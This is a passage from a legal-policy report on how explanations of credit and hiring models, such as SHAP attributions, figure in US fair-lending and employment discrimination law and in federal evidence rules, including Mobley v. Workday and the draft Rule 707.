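The CFPB's main argument for the change is that the text of ECOA doesn't provide for disparate-impact claims. The NCLC replies that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and that the Supreme Court approved disparate-impact claims under an employment law with similar wording. It adds that regulators and courts had read ECOA this way for about 50 years. This history is a strong point for the borrowers' side, but much of it consists of agencies' interpretations. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, courts no longer have to defer to those interpretations, or to the CFPB's new one.

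Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers then sued in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The NCLC represents the plaintiffs in the Massachusetts case, so its account of the rule is partly an advocate's.

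Other laws still allow disparate-impact claims. The federal Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and loans for home improvements. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, borrowers have to rely on state law. The NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there.

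In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over allegations that its automated model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. One of the disputed features was the average default rate at the applicant's college. An accurate explanation could have shown an applicant that her college counted against her, but finding out whether the feature had a disparate impact would have required comparing results across groups.

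Such comparisons also help lenders to fix a model. Blattner and colleagues found that some tools could identify the features most closely related to a gap between groups. But dropping a few of those features barely narrowed the gap and made the model much less accurate. Automated searches that accounted for fairness while building the model found better compromises. A lender required by state law to look for a less harmful alternative therefore shouldn't stop at the top few features in an explanation.

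Outsiders will also have less data on lenders' reasons. On 1 May 2026 the CFPB dropped denial reasons from the information that lenders must report about small business loans. A business can still ask why it was denied, but regulators and researchers can't use the reported data to check whether lenders give different reasons to similar firms.

### Guidance on banks' models

Bank supervisors also care whether models work, because a bad one can lose a bank money. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary statistical models and most machine learning, but not generative AI or AI agents.

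The guidance describes validation as checking whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. Banks can compare a model's forecasts with what later happened and have independent experts challenge its design. For models whose theory is hard to assess, the guidance suggests "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A bank that uses an explanation tool to check a model this way could approve a faulty model if it relies on one of the tools that did no better than chance in the FinRegLab study.

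The guidance isn't binding, and it states that supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. The OCC promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

A careful bank could also apply the guidance to its explanation software. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, and software that estimates Shapley values from a sample arguably fits that definition. The bank would then validate the software before using it, monitor it, and have someone independent challenge the choice of baseline. A bank that sends applicants inaccurate reasons breaks Regulation B, and supervisors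 can still act against it whether or not it follows the guidance.

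## Hiring tools under US employment discrimination law

US lenders must give rejected applicants their main reasons, but no general federal law requires the same of employers. A job applicant who thinks a screening tool discriminated against her usually has to sue and prove it. The main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII in 1991, so an agency can't remove them by changing a regulation. A claim has four steps:

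1. The applicant identifies a particular employment practice.
2. She shows that the practice causes a disparity between groups.
3. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
4. If the employer succeeds, she can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

Suppose an employer's tool screens 120 men and 100 women. It selects anyone who passes a skills test and has no career gap longer than a year. Half of each group passes the test, or 60 men and 50 women. Of these, 12 men and 20 women have a gap longer than that, so the tool selects 48 men and 30 women.

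### The four-fifths comparison

The tool selects 48 of 120 men (40%) and 30 of 100 women (30%), so the women's selection rate is 0.75 times the men's. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

This evidence is weak on its own. If the tool treated both groups alike, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time, and selecting two more women would bring the ratio up to 0.80. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. A large employer can pass the four-fifths test despite a real disparity. If it selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.90, but chance would almost never produce that gap. The Guidelines allow for both situations.

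A model explanation adds nothing to this comparison, but it may help with the next question, which part of the tool caused the gap.

### Why a zero for sex doesn't rebut the disparity

The tool never receives an applicant's sex, so an accurate attribution can assign sex a share of zero. As with the postcode in the loan example, this zero share doesn't rebut the disparity, because career gaps are more common among women and partly serve as a proxy for sex.

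A chart of average importance could mislead a court too. If all 220 applicants are the baseline and career gaps are equally common among those who fail the test, the average size of the Shapley values is 0.35 for the skills test and 0.21 for the career gap. The skills test ranks first because it decides the outcome for more applicants, but it causes none of the disparity, since men and women pass it at the same rate.

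An expert can find the cause by rerunning the tool with one rule removed at a time. Removing the gap rule eliminates the disparity because the tool then selects half of each group, while removing the skills test leaves the ratio at 0.75. Rerunning one résumé under a man's name, as in the earlier language-model example, would miss the problem because the résumé would still have the career gap.

### When the elements can't be separated

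Title VII normally requires an applicant to show that each practice she challenges causes a disparity. But if she can show that the elements of the employer's process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

An employer might argue that explanation software separates the elements by assigning each feature a share of the tool's output. Suppose another tool rejects only people who have both a career gap and a short last job. Among 100 men and 100 women, 40 of each sex have a career gap and 40 of each had a short last job. But 30 women and only 10 men have both, so the tool selects 70% of the women and 90% of the men.

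Neither feature is more common among women, and only the combination puts them at a disadvantage. Shapley values would still attribute 10 points of the 20-point gap to each feature, because the method splits their joint effect equally. Dropping either feature from the tool would remove the whole gap, so neither caused 10 points of it on its own.

An attribution therefore shouldn't by itself count as separating the elements of a model. Shapley values exist for any model, however much its features interact, so if assigning each feature a share were enough, the exception would never apply to a model. A better test is whether someone can remove an element, rerun the process and measure how the selection rates change. The first tool passes this test because each of its rules works alone. The second tool's two features have an effect only together, so the applicant has a good argument for treating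 its rule as one practice. US courts don't appear to have settled the question, and an applicant without access to the model would struggle to prove either view.

The plaintiff may not need the exception if the court accepts the whole tool as the challenged practice. Judge Rita Lin (2024) did so at an early stage of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the best-known lawsuit over AI hiring tools. Workday, a software company, objected that its tools varied between employers. Lin found the complaint sufficient because it plausibly alleged a "common component" that discriminated.

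### Validating a selection procedure

At the third step, the employer has to justify the practice. The Uniform Guidelines describe three kinds of study that can validate a selection procedure:

- A criterion-related study compares people's scores with their performance at work.
- A content study shows that a test is a fair sample of the job's tasks, such as a typing test for a typist.
- A construct study shows that the procedure measures a trait, such as leadership, and that the trait matters for the job.

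For a criterion-related study, the employer could score 200 current staff with its tool and compare the scores with their performance ratings. If 70 of the 100 highest scorers have good ratings, compared with 50 of the 100 lowest, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, the threshold generally used under the Guidelines. The employer would also have to show that the ratings are fair and measure something important to the job.

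Validating an explanation can't replace such a study, because it shows only that the stated reason matches the tool's calculation. An expert might confirm that a woman who passed the skills test lost her interview because of a career gap, but that doesn't show that people with career gaps do the job any worse.

An accurate explanation can still help the applicant at this step by identifying which part of the tool the employer has to defend. The tool's good overall result might come entirely from the skills test. The employer should therefore take the staff who passed the test and compare the performance of those who had a career gap with those who didn't. If the two groups perform equally well, the employer has little justification for the gap rule.

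Age claims come under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which allows an employer to defend a practice by proving that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age. This is easier to prove than business necessity.

### Showing a less discriminatory alternative

The obvious alternative in this example is to drop the gap rule, which would give 110 people an interview instead of 78. If the employer can interview only 78, it could raise the pass mark on the skills test. The applicant would need evidence that the changed tool meets the employer's needs as well as the old one and still narrows the disparity. The employer can't set a lower pass mark for women, because Title VII bans different pass marks by sex or race.

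An attribution can suggest which feature to remove, but removing it may barely reduce disparities, as in the FinRegLab credit study, so someone has to build and test the alternative model. A hiring model retrained without career gaps might rely on another proxy for the same protected trait, such as the time since an applicant's last promotion. An expert should compare selection rates again after retraining, because zero attribution to career gaps doesn't show that the disparity has shrunk.

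### Federal enforcement since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest possible priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close pending charges that relied only on disparate impact. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) also reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII.

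The order doesn't repeal the statute, and applicants can still sue after filing a charge with the EEOC. Even before the order, the agency had done little in court about AI hiring. According to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Seyfarth, the agency had never brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, though it filed a brief supporting the plaintiff in *Mobley*. Applicants mainly lose an agency that could demand records from employers, and they now have to get that evidence through their own lawsuits.

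### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him. He sued Workday in February 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

In the July 2024 ruling, Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer hands its screening over to the vendor. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, but let the disparate-impact claims continue. One rejection had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley applied. The timing is good evidence that software made the decision, but it doesn't show which features the software used. At that stage, Mobley only had to make a plausible allegation.

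In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim against Workday (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). The court treated Workday's use of its recommendation system as a unified policy. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal standard for this step was low. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

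The case also shows how features that stand in for a protected trait can support a claim. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, alleges that hiring tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. Lin let that disability claim continue in June 2026, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

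#### What the plaintiffs could obtain

In 2025 the plaintiffs were already asking for applicants' demographics, audit results and details of the algorithms, according to Seyfarth's *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025). Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on several requests in May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, give the results:

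| What the plaintiffs wanted | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's bias-testing data | Refused | Workday's lawyers chose the data and used the tests to give legal advice |
| Customers' applicant data | Refused | Workday has no legal right to obtain it on demand |
| Workday's own workforce and contractor-compliance filings | Granted | Workday uses the same tools for its own hiring |

The refusals matter because the plaintiffs need applicant data to calculate selection rates. Some of the employers they asked told them to get it from Workday, and Beeler encouraged the parties to work this out. The workforce filings are a poor substitute because a count of employees doesn't show how many people from each group applied.

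The privilege protecting Workday's tests has limits. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers, says the privilege covers the lawyers' selection and analysis of data but not the raw applicant data. It also says a company risks losing the privilege if it uses favourable test results to defend itself in court. The same risk would probably apply if a company offered favourable SHAP charts from a privileged study and withheld the rest. Lin upheld Beeler's ruling in June 2026.

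#### Where the case stands

Lin ruled in March 2026 that the ADEA protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reports. In her latest ruling, in July, she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify nationwide classes.

Workday opposed that request on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. This objection matters because an explanation of a model is irrelevant to someone whose application never went through it. The employers' settings and logs are the best evidence of whether the features were on.

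Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data didn't include it, and gave no opinion on causation. It adds that applicants reported the same results, either a rejection or no reply, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that hadn't.

Comparing employers with and without the features is a sensible way to look for causation, but those reports can't settle it. BIN 1230 reports more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Most applicants would therefore get a rejection or no reply with or without the features. If a feature cut someone's chances from 8% to 4%, she would hardly notice, but a comparison of thousands of applicants could detect it. The court will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

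### Whether Eightfold's scores are consumer reports

In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, the plaintiffs are suing another company that assesses job applicants for employers, but they don't need to prove discrimination because their claims are under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) describes their argument that Eightfold's "Match Score", which ranks candidates, is a consumer report under the Act. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), they allege that Eightfold compiled their personal data without the required disclosures or consent.

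If they are right, an employer that plans to reject an applicant because of a score would first have to give her a copy of the report and a chance to dispute it. She could correct a wrong job title or a missing qualification before being rejected. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) adds that the employer must send a second notice if it goes ahead with the rejection. She probably still wouldn't learn how the tool calculated her score, because the Act's rule about disclosing key factors covers credit scores.

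The National Law Review puts damages at $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of a million people could claim at least $100 million without showing that the scores were biased or inaccurate.

In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it only supplies software that employers use internally to analyse information from applicants (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). That argument would be good if the tool used only the applicant's résumé and the employer's own records, but it is much weaker if Eightfold added information from elsewhere, as the plaintiffs allege. According to *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, the court may have to decide whether an exemption for first-hand dealings with a consumer applies and whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency.

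### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate. In the first example, an audit by sex would report 1.00 for men and 0.75 for women, but it wouldn't have to mention career gaps. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

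If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 100, of whom 70 are men and 30 are women. The ratio in the audit would be 1.00, although women are interviewed at 0.43 times the rate of men. The audits also don't cover age or disability, two of the main issues in *Mobley*.

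In 2024, researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audit reports. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. Employers with bad ratios have a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to them, so the published audits are a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

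Enforcement has been weak too, although penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). New York's state comptroller reviewed enforcement in December 2025 and found at least 17 possible violations in the same 32 companies where the city had found one.

### State rules in California, Illinois and Colorado

California's employment regulations on automated decisions took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to hiring tools and require employers to keep the related data for four years. They also let courts consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias, how well it did so and what it found. An employer that wants credit for its testing may have to disclose tests that its lawyers would rather keep privileged.

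California law could also help applicants outside the state. In the June 2026 *Mobley* ruling, Lin allowed claims under it because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Starting in January 2027, separate California privacy rules are due to let applicants ask about the logic of some hiring tools.

Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. It also requires them to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring, and bans the use of zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups. A validated attribution could help show whether a tool uses zip codes. An older Illinois law requires employers that use AI to analyse video interviews to explain beforehand how the AI works and what general characteristics it assesses.

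Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further than either state's law by requiring employers to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for a decision in which AI was a substantial factor, along with a chance to correct wrong data and appeal. xAI challenged the Act in court, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* reports that a federal judge suspended enforcement on 27 April 2026, before the Act was due to take effect on 30 June. Both sides had asked for a pause because the legislature might replace or amend the Act, so applicants should check the current statute before relying on the original right to reasons.

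## Admitting model explanations as evidence in US courts

A borrower or job applicant who gets access to a model still needs the judge to admit her expert's analysis before the jury can hear it. In federal court, Rule 702 governs expert testimony. It doesn't clearly cover a printout offered without an expert, and a proposed rule to fill that gap is still a draft.

### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

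The party that offers an expert must show that four things are more likely true than not:

- The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- The testimony comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

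An amendment that took effect in December 2023 put the more-likely-than-not standard into the rule's text. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, many courts and litigants had been treating these requirements as questions of how much weight the jury should give the testimony. A judge might therefore have let in a doubtful analysis and left the other side to attack it in cross-examination. Now the judge has to find that the testimony meets each requirement before the jury hears it. The amendment also tied the last requirement to the expert's opinion, so even an expert with a sound method shouldn't claim more than the method supports.

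Judges usually start with five factors when deciding whether a method is reliable: testing, peer review, error rate, standards for using the method, and general acceptance among specialists. The factors come from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a Supreme Court case about whether a drug had caused birth defects. According to the law firm BLB&G (2026), Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge who has written about AI evidence, recommends *Daubert* as guidance for lawyers who offer such evidence.

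Judges can apply the factors flexibly. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the same duty to all expert testimony and focused on whether the expert's method supported the specific conclusion. Inspecting a tyre by sight and touch might be a reasonable method in general but still not show why a particular tyre failed. Similarly, explanation software may be reliable for finding a fault in a model but not for proving why a bank refused an applicant.

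### A SHAP analysis in the loan case

Suppose the bank's letter gave high debt as the only reason for the refusal. The applicant sues, saying the letter left out a principal reason, her short credit history. The bank's expert proposes to testify, based on a SHAP analysis, that debt was the main reason because it lowered her score by 85 points and her short history lowered it by 55. As before, 80% of the bank's applicants have high debt and 10% have a short history.

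The judge should first ask what the expert analysed. Sufficient data would include the version of the model that scored her, the inputs it received and any comparison data from that time. A substitute model trained on public data wouldn't be enough. The judge can also consider material the jury may never see, such as an unpublished validation study, because the evidence rules mostly don't bind judges when deciding admissibility.

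The method gets a mixed result on the *Daubert* factors:

| Factor | SHAP on a bank's model |
|---|---|
| Testing | Possible. An expert can run the software on models with known workings, or compare its estimates with an exact calculation. |
| Peer review | Extensive, but some of the published studies report serious faults. |
| Error rate | Measurable for the calculation. There is no general rate for naming "the main reason". |
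| Standards | No general standard fixes the baseline. For credit refusals, the commentary to Regulation B comes closest. |
| General acceptance | Developers use SHAP widely, but they disagree about what to do when another method gives a different answer. |

An expert can state an error rate for part of the work. The loan example has only two possible orders of features, so the exact calculation is easy. If the software instead drew four orders at random, it would wrongly rank credit history first if all four began with debt, which would happen 1 time in 16. With 24 orders, it would make this mistake about once in 1,300 runs. A judge should want to know this error rate, but it covers only the arithmetic, not whether the expert chose the right comparison.

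The bank's testimony fails on that point. Its figures use the faultless baseline, which the commentary to Regulation B wouldn't allow here. Her credit history ranks first under both comparisons the commentary does allow, with all applicants and with those who narrowly passed. The calculation is exact, but the opinion that debt was the main reason doesn't reliably apply it to this dispute.

The bank would probably reply that the choice of baseline affects the weight of the expert's opinion rather than its admissibility, and that the applicant's lawyer can raise it in cross-examination. That argument was stronger before 2023. The baseline determines whether the opinion answers the legal question, so the judge should settle it before the jury hears the numbers. If only 10% of applicants had high debt, the two accepted comparisons would give different main reasons. Both experts could then testify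 on a sound basis, although the commentary would let the bank choose either method.

The bank's expert could give a narrower opinion, that debt accounts for 85 of the 140 points separating this applicant's score from a faultless applicant's. That is true, but it doesn't help a jury decide whether the letter left out a principal reason. It could also mislead jurors, because clearing her debt would have raised her score by 110 points, not 85. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence when the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

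The applicant's expert could use the same software with all applicants as the baseline, and that testimony should be admissible. A ruling that SHAP "is reliable" or "is unreliable" would therefore be too broad to help the next judge. With a scorecard this simple, either expert would do better to show the jury the formula and run it again with one fault removed. SHAP is more useful when a model has hundreds of features and its formula is too long to read aloud.

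### DNA software as a precedent

No well-known US ruling decides whether a SHAP or LIME analysis meets Rule 702, but courts have begun to rule on other uses of AI by experts. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York state case, an expert had checked his damages figures with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, but couldn't recall what he had asked it. The judge asked Copilot the same question on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. An expert who can't produce the settings and random seed behind a SHAP chart could face the same objection.

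Software that analyses mixed DNA is a closer precedent. Several people may leave DNA on a gun, and a laboratory often can't separate their contributions by eye. Probabilistic genotyping software models how the mixture could have arisen and reports:

Likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the results if he didn't

In *United States v. Gissantaner*, prosecutors charged a man with illegally possessing a gun that carried DNA from three people. A program called STRmix calculated that the DNA results were 49 million times more likely if he was one of the three than if he was not. The trial judge excluded this evidence, but the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in 2021.

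The appeals court relied heavily on tests with mixtures that laboratories had made themselves from known people's DNA. In one study, STRmix correctly excluded 99.1% of about 300,000 people who hadn't contributed DNA. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had discussed the program, and more than 45 laboratories used it, including the FBI's. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), a federal trial court in Pennsylvania admitted results from TrueAllele, a rival program also supported by validation studies.

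The false inclusions in the STRmix study mostly had low likelihood ratios, so the strength of a result gave some guide to how far to trust it. Studies of explanation software should likewise report error rates separately for clear and close cases. Suppose software names the right main reason in 90 of 100 test decisions. If 80 of those decisions had one clearly dominant reason and the software got them all right, it got only 10 of the 20 close ones right. For an applicant whose top two reasons nearly tie, the relevant accuracy is 50%, and an expert who told the jury it was 90% would mislead them.

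The analogy with DNA testing fails when there is no known right answer to test against. A laboratory knows whose DNA is in a test mixture because its staff put it there. Researchers can also build a model whose reasons they know, but testing cannot show how to divide a joint penalty, like the one in the loan scorecard, among the factors that produce it. The expert has to choose a definition of each factor's share, and the judge has to decide whether that definition suits the claim.

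Models also vary more than DNA samples do. A laboratory can test the software on mixtures with the same number of people and the same amount of DNA as the disputed sample, but a bank's model may combine features in ways that no test model did.

Evidence about a model can be easier to check than evidence about DNA, though. An expert with the right version of the model can rerun the disputed application, whereas nobody can go back and watch who handled the gun. If the expert testifies that the applicant would have scored 670 without high debt, the other side can check that in a few seconds, so the claim doesn't depend on an error rate from other cases.

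### AI output without an expert

The bank could try to avoid calling an expert by having an employee who handles refusals bring the explanation software's printout to court and read out that debt is listed first. Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on AI to reach a conclusion, but the employee isn't offering an opinion of her own. The committee's example of this situation is a facial recognition result offered by someone who merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works.

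The rules on authenticity don't fill the gap, because the bank's printout could be genuine and still give the wrong reason. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify, without testifying, that a record came from a computer process. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate an item by showing that the process "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a law review essay, discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authenticity with reliability. The standard is low in any case, because the party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party claims.

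Some computer output can be admitted without expert testimony. At the committee's May 2026 meeting, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, and Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, discussed Cellebrite, a tool that copies data from phones. Owens thought a plain copy of a phone might not need an expert, but wanted more scrutiny when AI analyses the data to find patterns or infer relationships. Roth said a judge could currently admit such an analysis through an ordinary witness without testing it under Rule 702. By Owens's reasoning, the bank's log of an applicant's inputs and score might not need an expert, but a ranking of the reasons for her score would need more scrutiny because it is an analysis.

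### Proposed Rule 707

In response, the committee proposed a new Rule 707. The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025) published it for comment in August 2025. The rule would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony when given by a witness. It exempted simple scientific instruments.

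The committee held two public hearings in January 2026. It had received 59 written comments by the 16 February deadline, of which 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The May agenda of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives the total as more than 70.

Many critics thought the rule was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, pointed out in its comment, *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), that a computer printout is literally machine-generated. It also warned that the rule would lead to "more unreliable testimony, not less". The worry was that a party could read the rule as permission to offer machine output without an expert witness. Roth replied, in a quote published in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, that "the status quo already allows this".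 She is right, but a rule can still encourage a practice that few lawyers had thought of trying.

Others wanted a separate set of standards for AI instead of Rule 702's language about experts. The committee's reporter, who drafts its proposals, objected that the same AI output would then face different tests depending on whether an expert presented it. On timing, the Justice Department said the problem hadn't yet arisen in court and that judges could already require an expert where they saw a need. Owens, however, said federal defenders were already seeing such evidence. NACDL (2026), an association of criminal defence lawyers, supported the committee's aims but asked it to pause.

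On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It preferred a revised draft, but chose to hear from technical experts and practising lawyers before publishing it for a second round of comments. The revised draft makes these changes:

- It covers evidence that is a product of "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, and drops the exception for simple instruments.
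- It writes Rule 702's four requirements into Rule 707 itself.
- It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances.
- It requires reasonable notice to the other side.
- It exempts facts that a court can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps.

The new wording may not cover explanation software. The draft defines AI as a system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set. A credit model does that, but SHAP only divides up a score the model has already produced. The bank could argue that its printout is ordinary software output and falls outside the rule. The applicant could answer that the printout is also a product of the credit model, since SHAP got its numbers by running the model. Roth had suggested covering "computer-generated conclusions",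 which would include a ranking of reasons whether or not the software that produced it counts as AI.

The draft could also burden the wrong party. Suppose the applicant wants to use the bank's printout against the bank because the printout ranks her age first. Read literally, the draft would make her prove, probably with an expert, that the bank's software is reliable, even though the bank chose the software and relied on it. The final text should address this case.

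The committee met again in Boston on 15 October. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the purpose of the October symposium as deciding whether Rule 707 and a companion rule on deepfakes are necessary and, if so, how to write them. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that the day opened with a panel on deepfakes, where experts from OpenAI and Meta doubted that people could reliably detect them. Deepfakes are forgeries, so they pose a different problem from the bank's printout, which is openly the work of a machine.

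Rule 707 remains a draft as of December 2026, so judges still have to rely on the existing rules. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

### When nobody can explain the process

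The note accompanying the revised draft says that when nobody can explain an AI system's results, a court should "in most cases" find that the party offering them hasn't shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

This cautious approach gives explanations too much credit. A bank whose model is hard to understand could attach a SHAP chart and claim to have explained the process. In the cancer study by Bordt and colleagues, SHAP explanations of an accurate classifier looked much like those of one trained on random labels. A judge who treated such explanations as proof of reliability could have admitted evidence from either classifier. If the disputed fact is whether a patient had cancer, a low error rate on similar patients is much better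 evidence than an account of how the classifier weighed its inputs.

An explanation is still useful, because a validation study covers only the conditions that someone tested, and an explanation may show that the disputed case was different. If a software fault had corrupted a postcode field that the model relied on, for example, the model's excellent record on clean data wouldn't apply. Explanations are best used here to find reasons why the validation might not carry over to the case. The draft note supports that kind of check, because it includes the question of whether anyone has validated the process in sufficiently similar circumstances.

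The party must also validate the output it offers. For a SHAP printout, that means showing how often the software identifies the reasons correctly, not how well the credit model predicts defaults. The note sensibly gives no figure for a "low" rate of error, because the acceptable rate depends on the claim. But it should make clear that the party must give the error rate for that claim.

The note's questions include whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it. SHAP does fairly well on this because anyone can inspect and test the open-source version. But the bank's model may be closed to everyone outside the bank, and an opponent who can study only SHAP can't find out whether it worked properly on that model.

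Under the draft, a party could still use an expert to satisfy the judge, then show the jury the output without calling that expert. The jurors would see a list of reasons that looks certain, and the other side would have nobody to question about it. The note suggests telling jurors that machine output can be wrong. The other side could also call its own expert or show that the system's outputs are inconsistent. For example, it might rerun the explanation software with a different random seed and get a different main reason.

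### Treating AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes another way to close the gap. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he thinks existing rules deal adequately with experts who use AI and with forgeries, but not with ordinary witnesses who repeat an AI system's output. In his view, nothing squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

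If a person had told the officer this, the hearsay rule would usually exclude it. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. The current definition covers only statements by people. Bellin would extend it to statements by AI, so that courts would exclude them unless an exception applied.

The committee has doubted that the hearsay rule suits AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This objection is weaker than it seems, because courts also apply the rule to statements by people who have died, and they exclude many of those statements because nobody can cross-examine the speaker.

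The proposal would also help an applicant who wants to use the bank's printout against it. Under existing law, a party generally can't raise a hearsay objection to its own statement when the other side offers it. If courts treated the printout as a statement the bank had adopted, the applicant could use it without proving that the bank's software works.

If courts treated model explanations as hearsay, the exception for business records could make them too easy to admit. It admits records that an organisation makes routinely, unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. A bank that runs SHAP on every refusal might argue that the printouts qualify. The applicant would then have to show that the software is unreliable, whereas Rule 707, if it covered the printouts, would require the bank to show that it is reliable. The bank is in a much better position to carry that burden because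 it has the model, the settings and the records. Legislators or rulemakers who adopt the hearsay approach should require a party that offers its own routine AI explanations to show that it has validated them.

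## Disclosure, defect and causation in lawsuits over a model's decision

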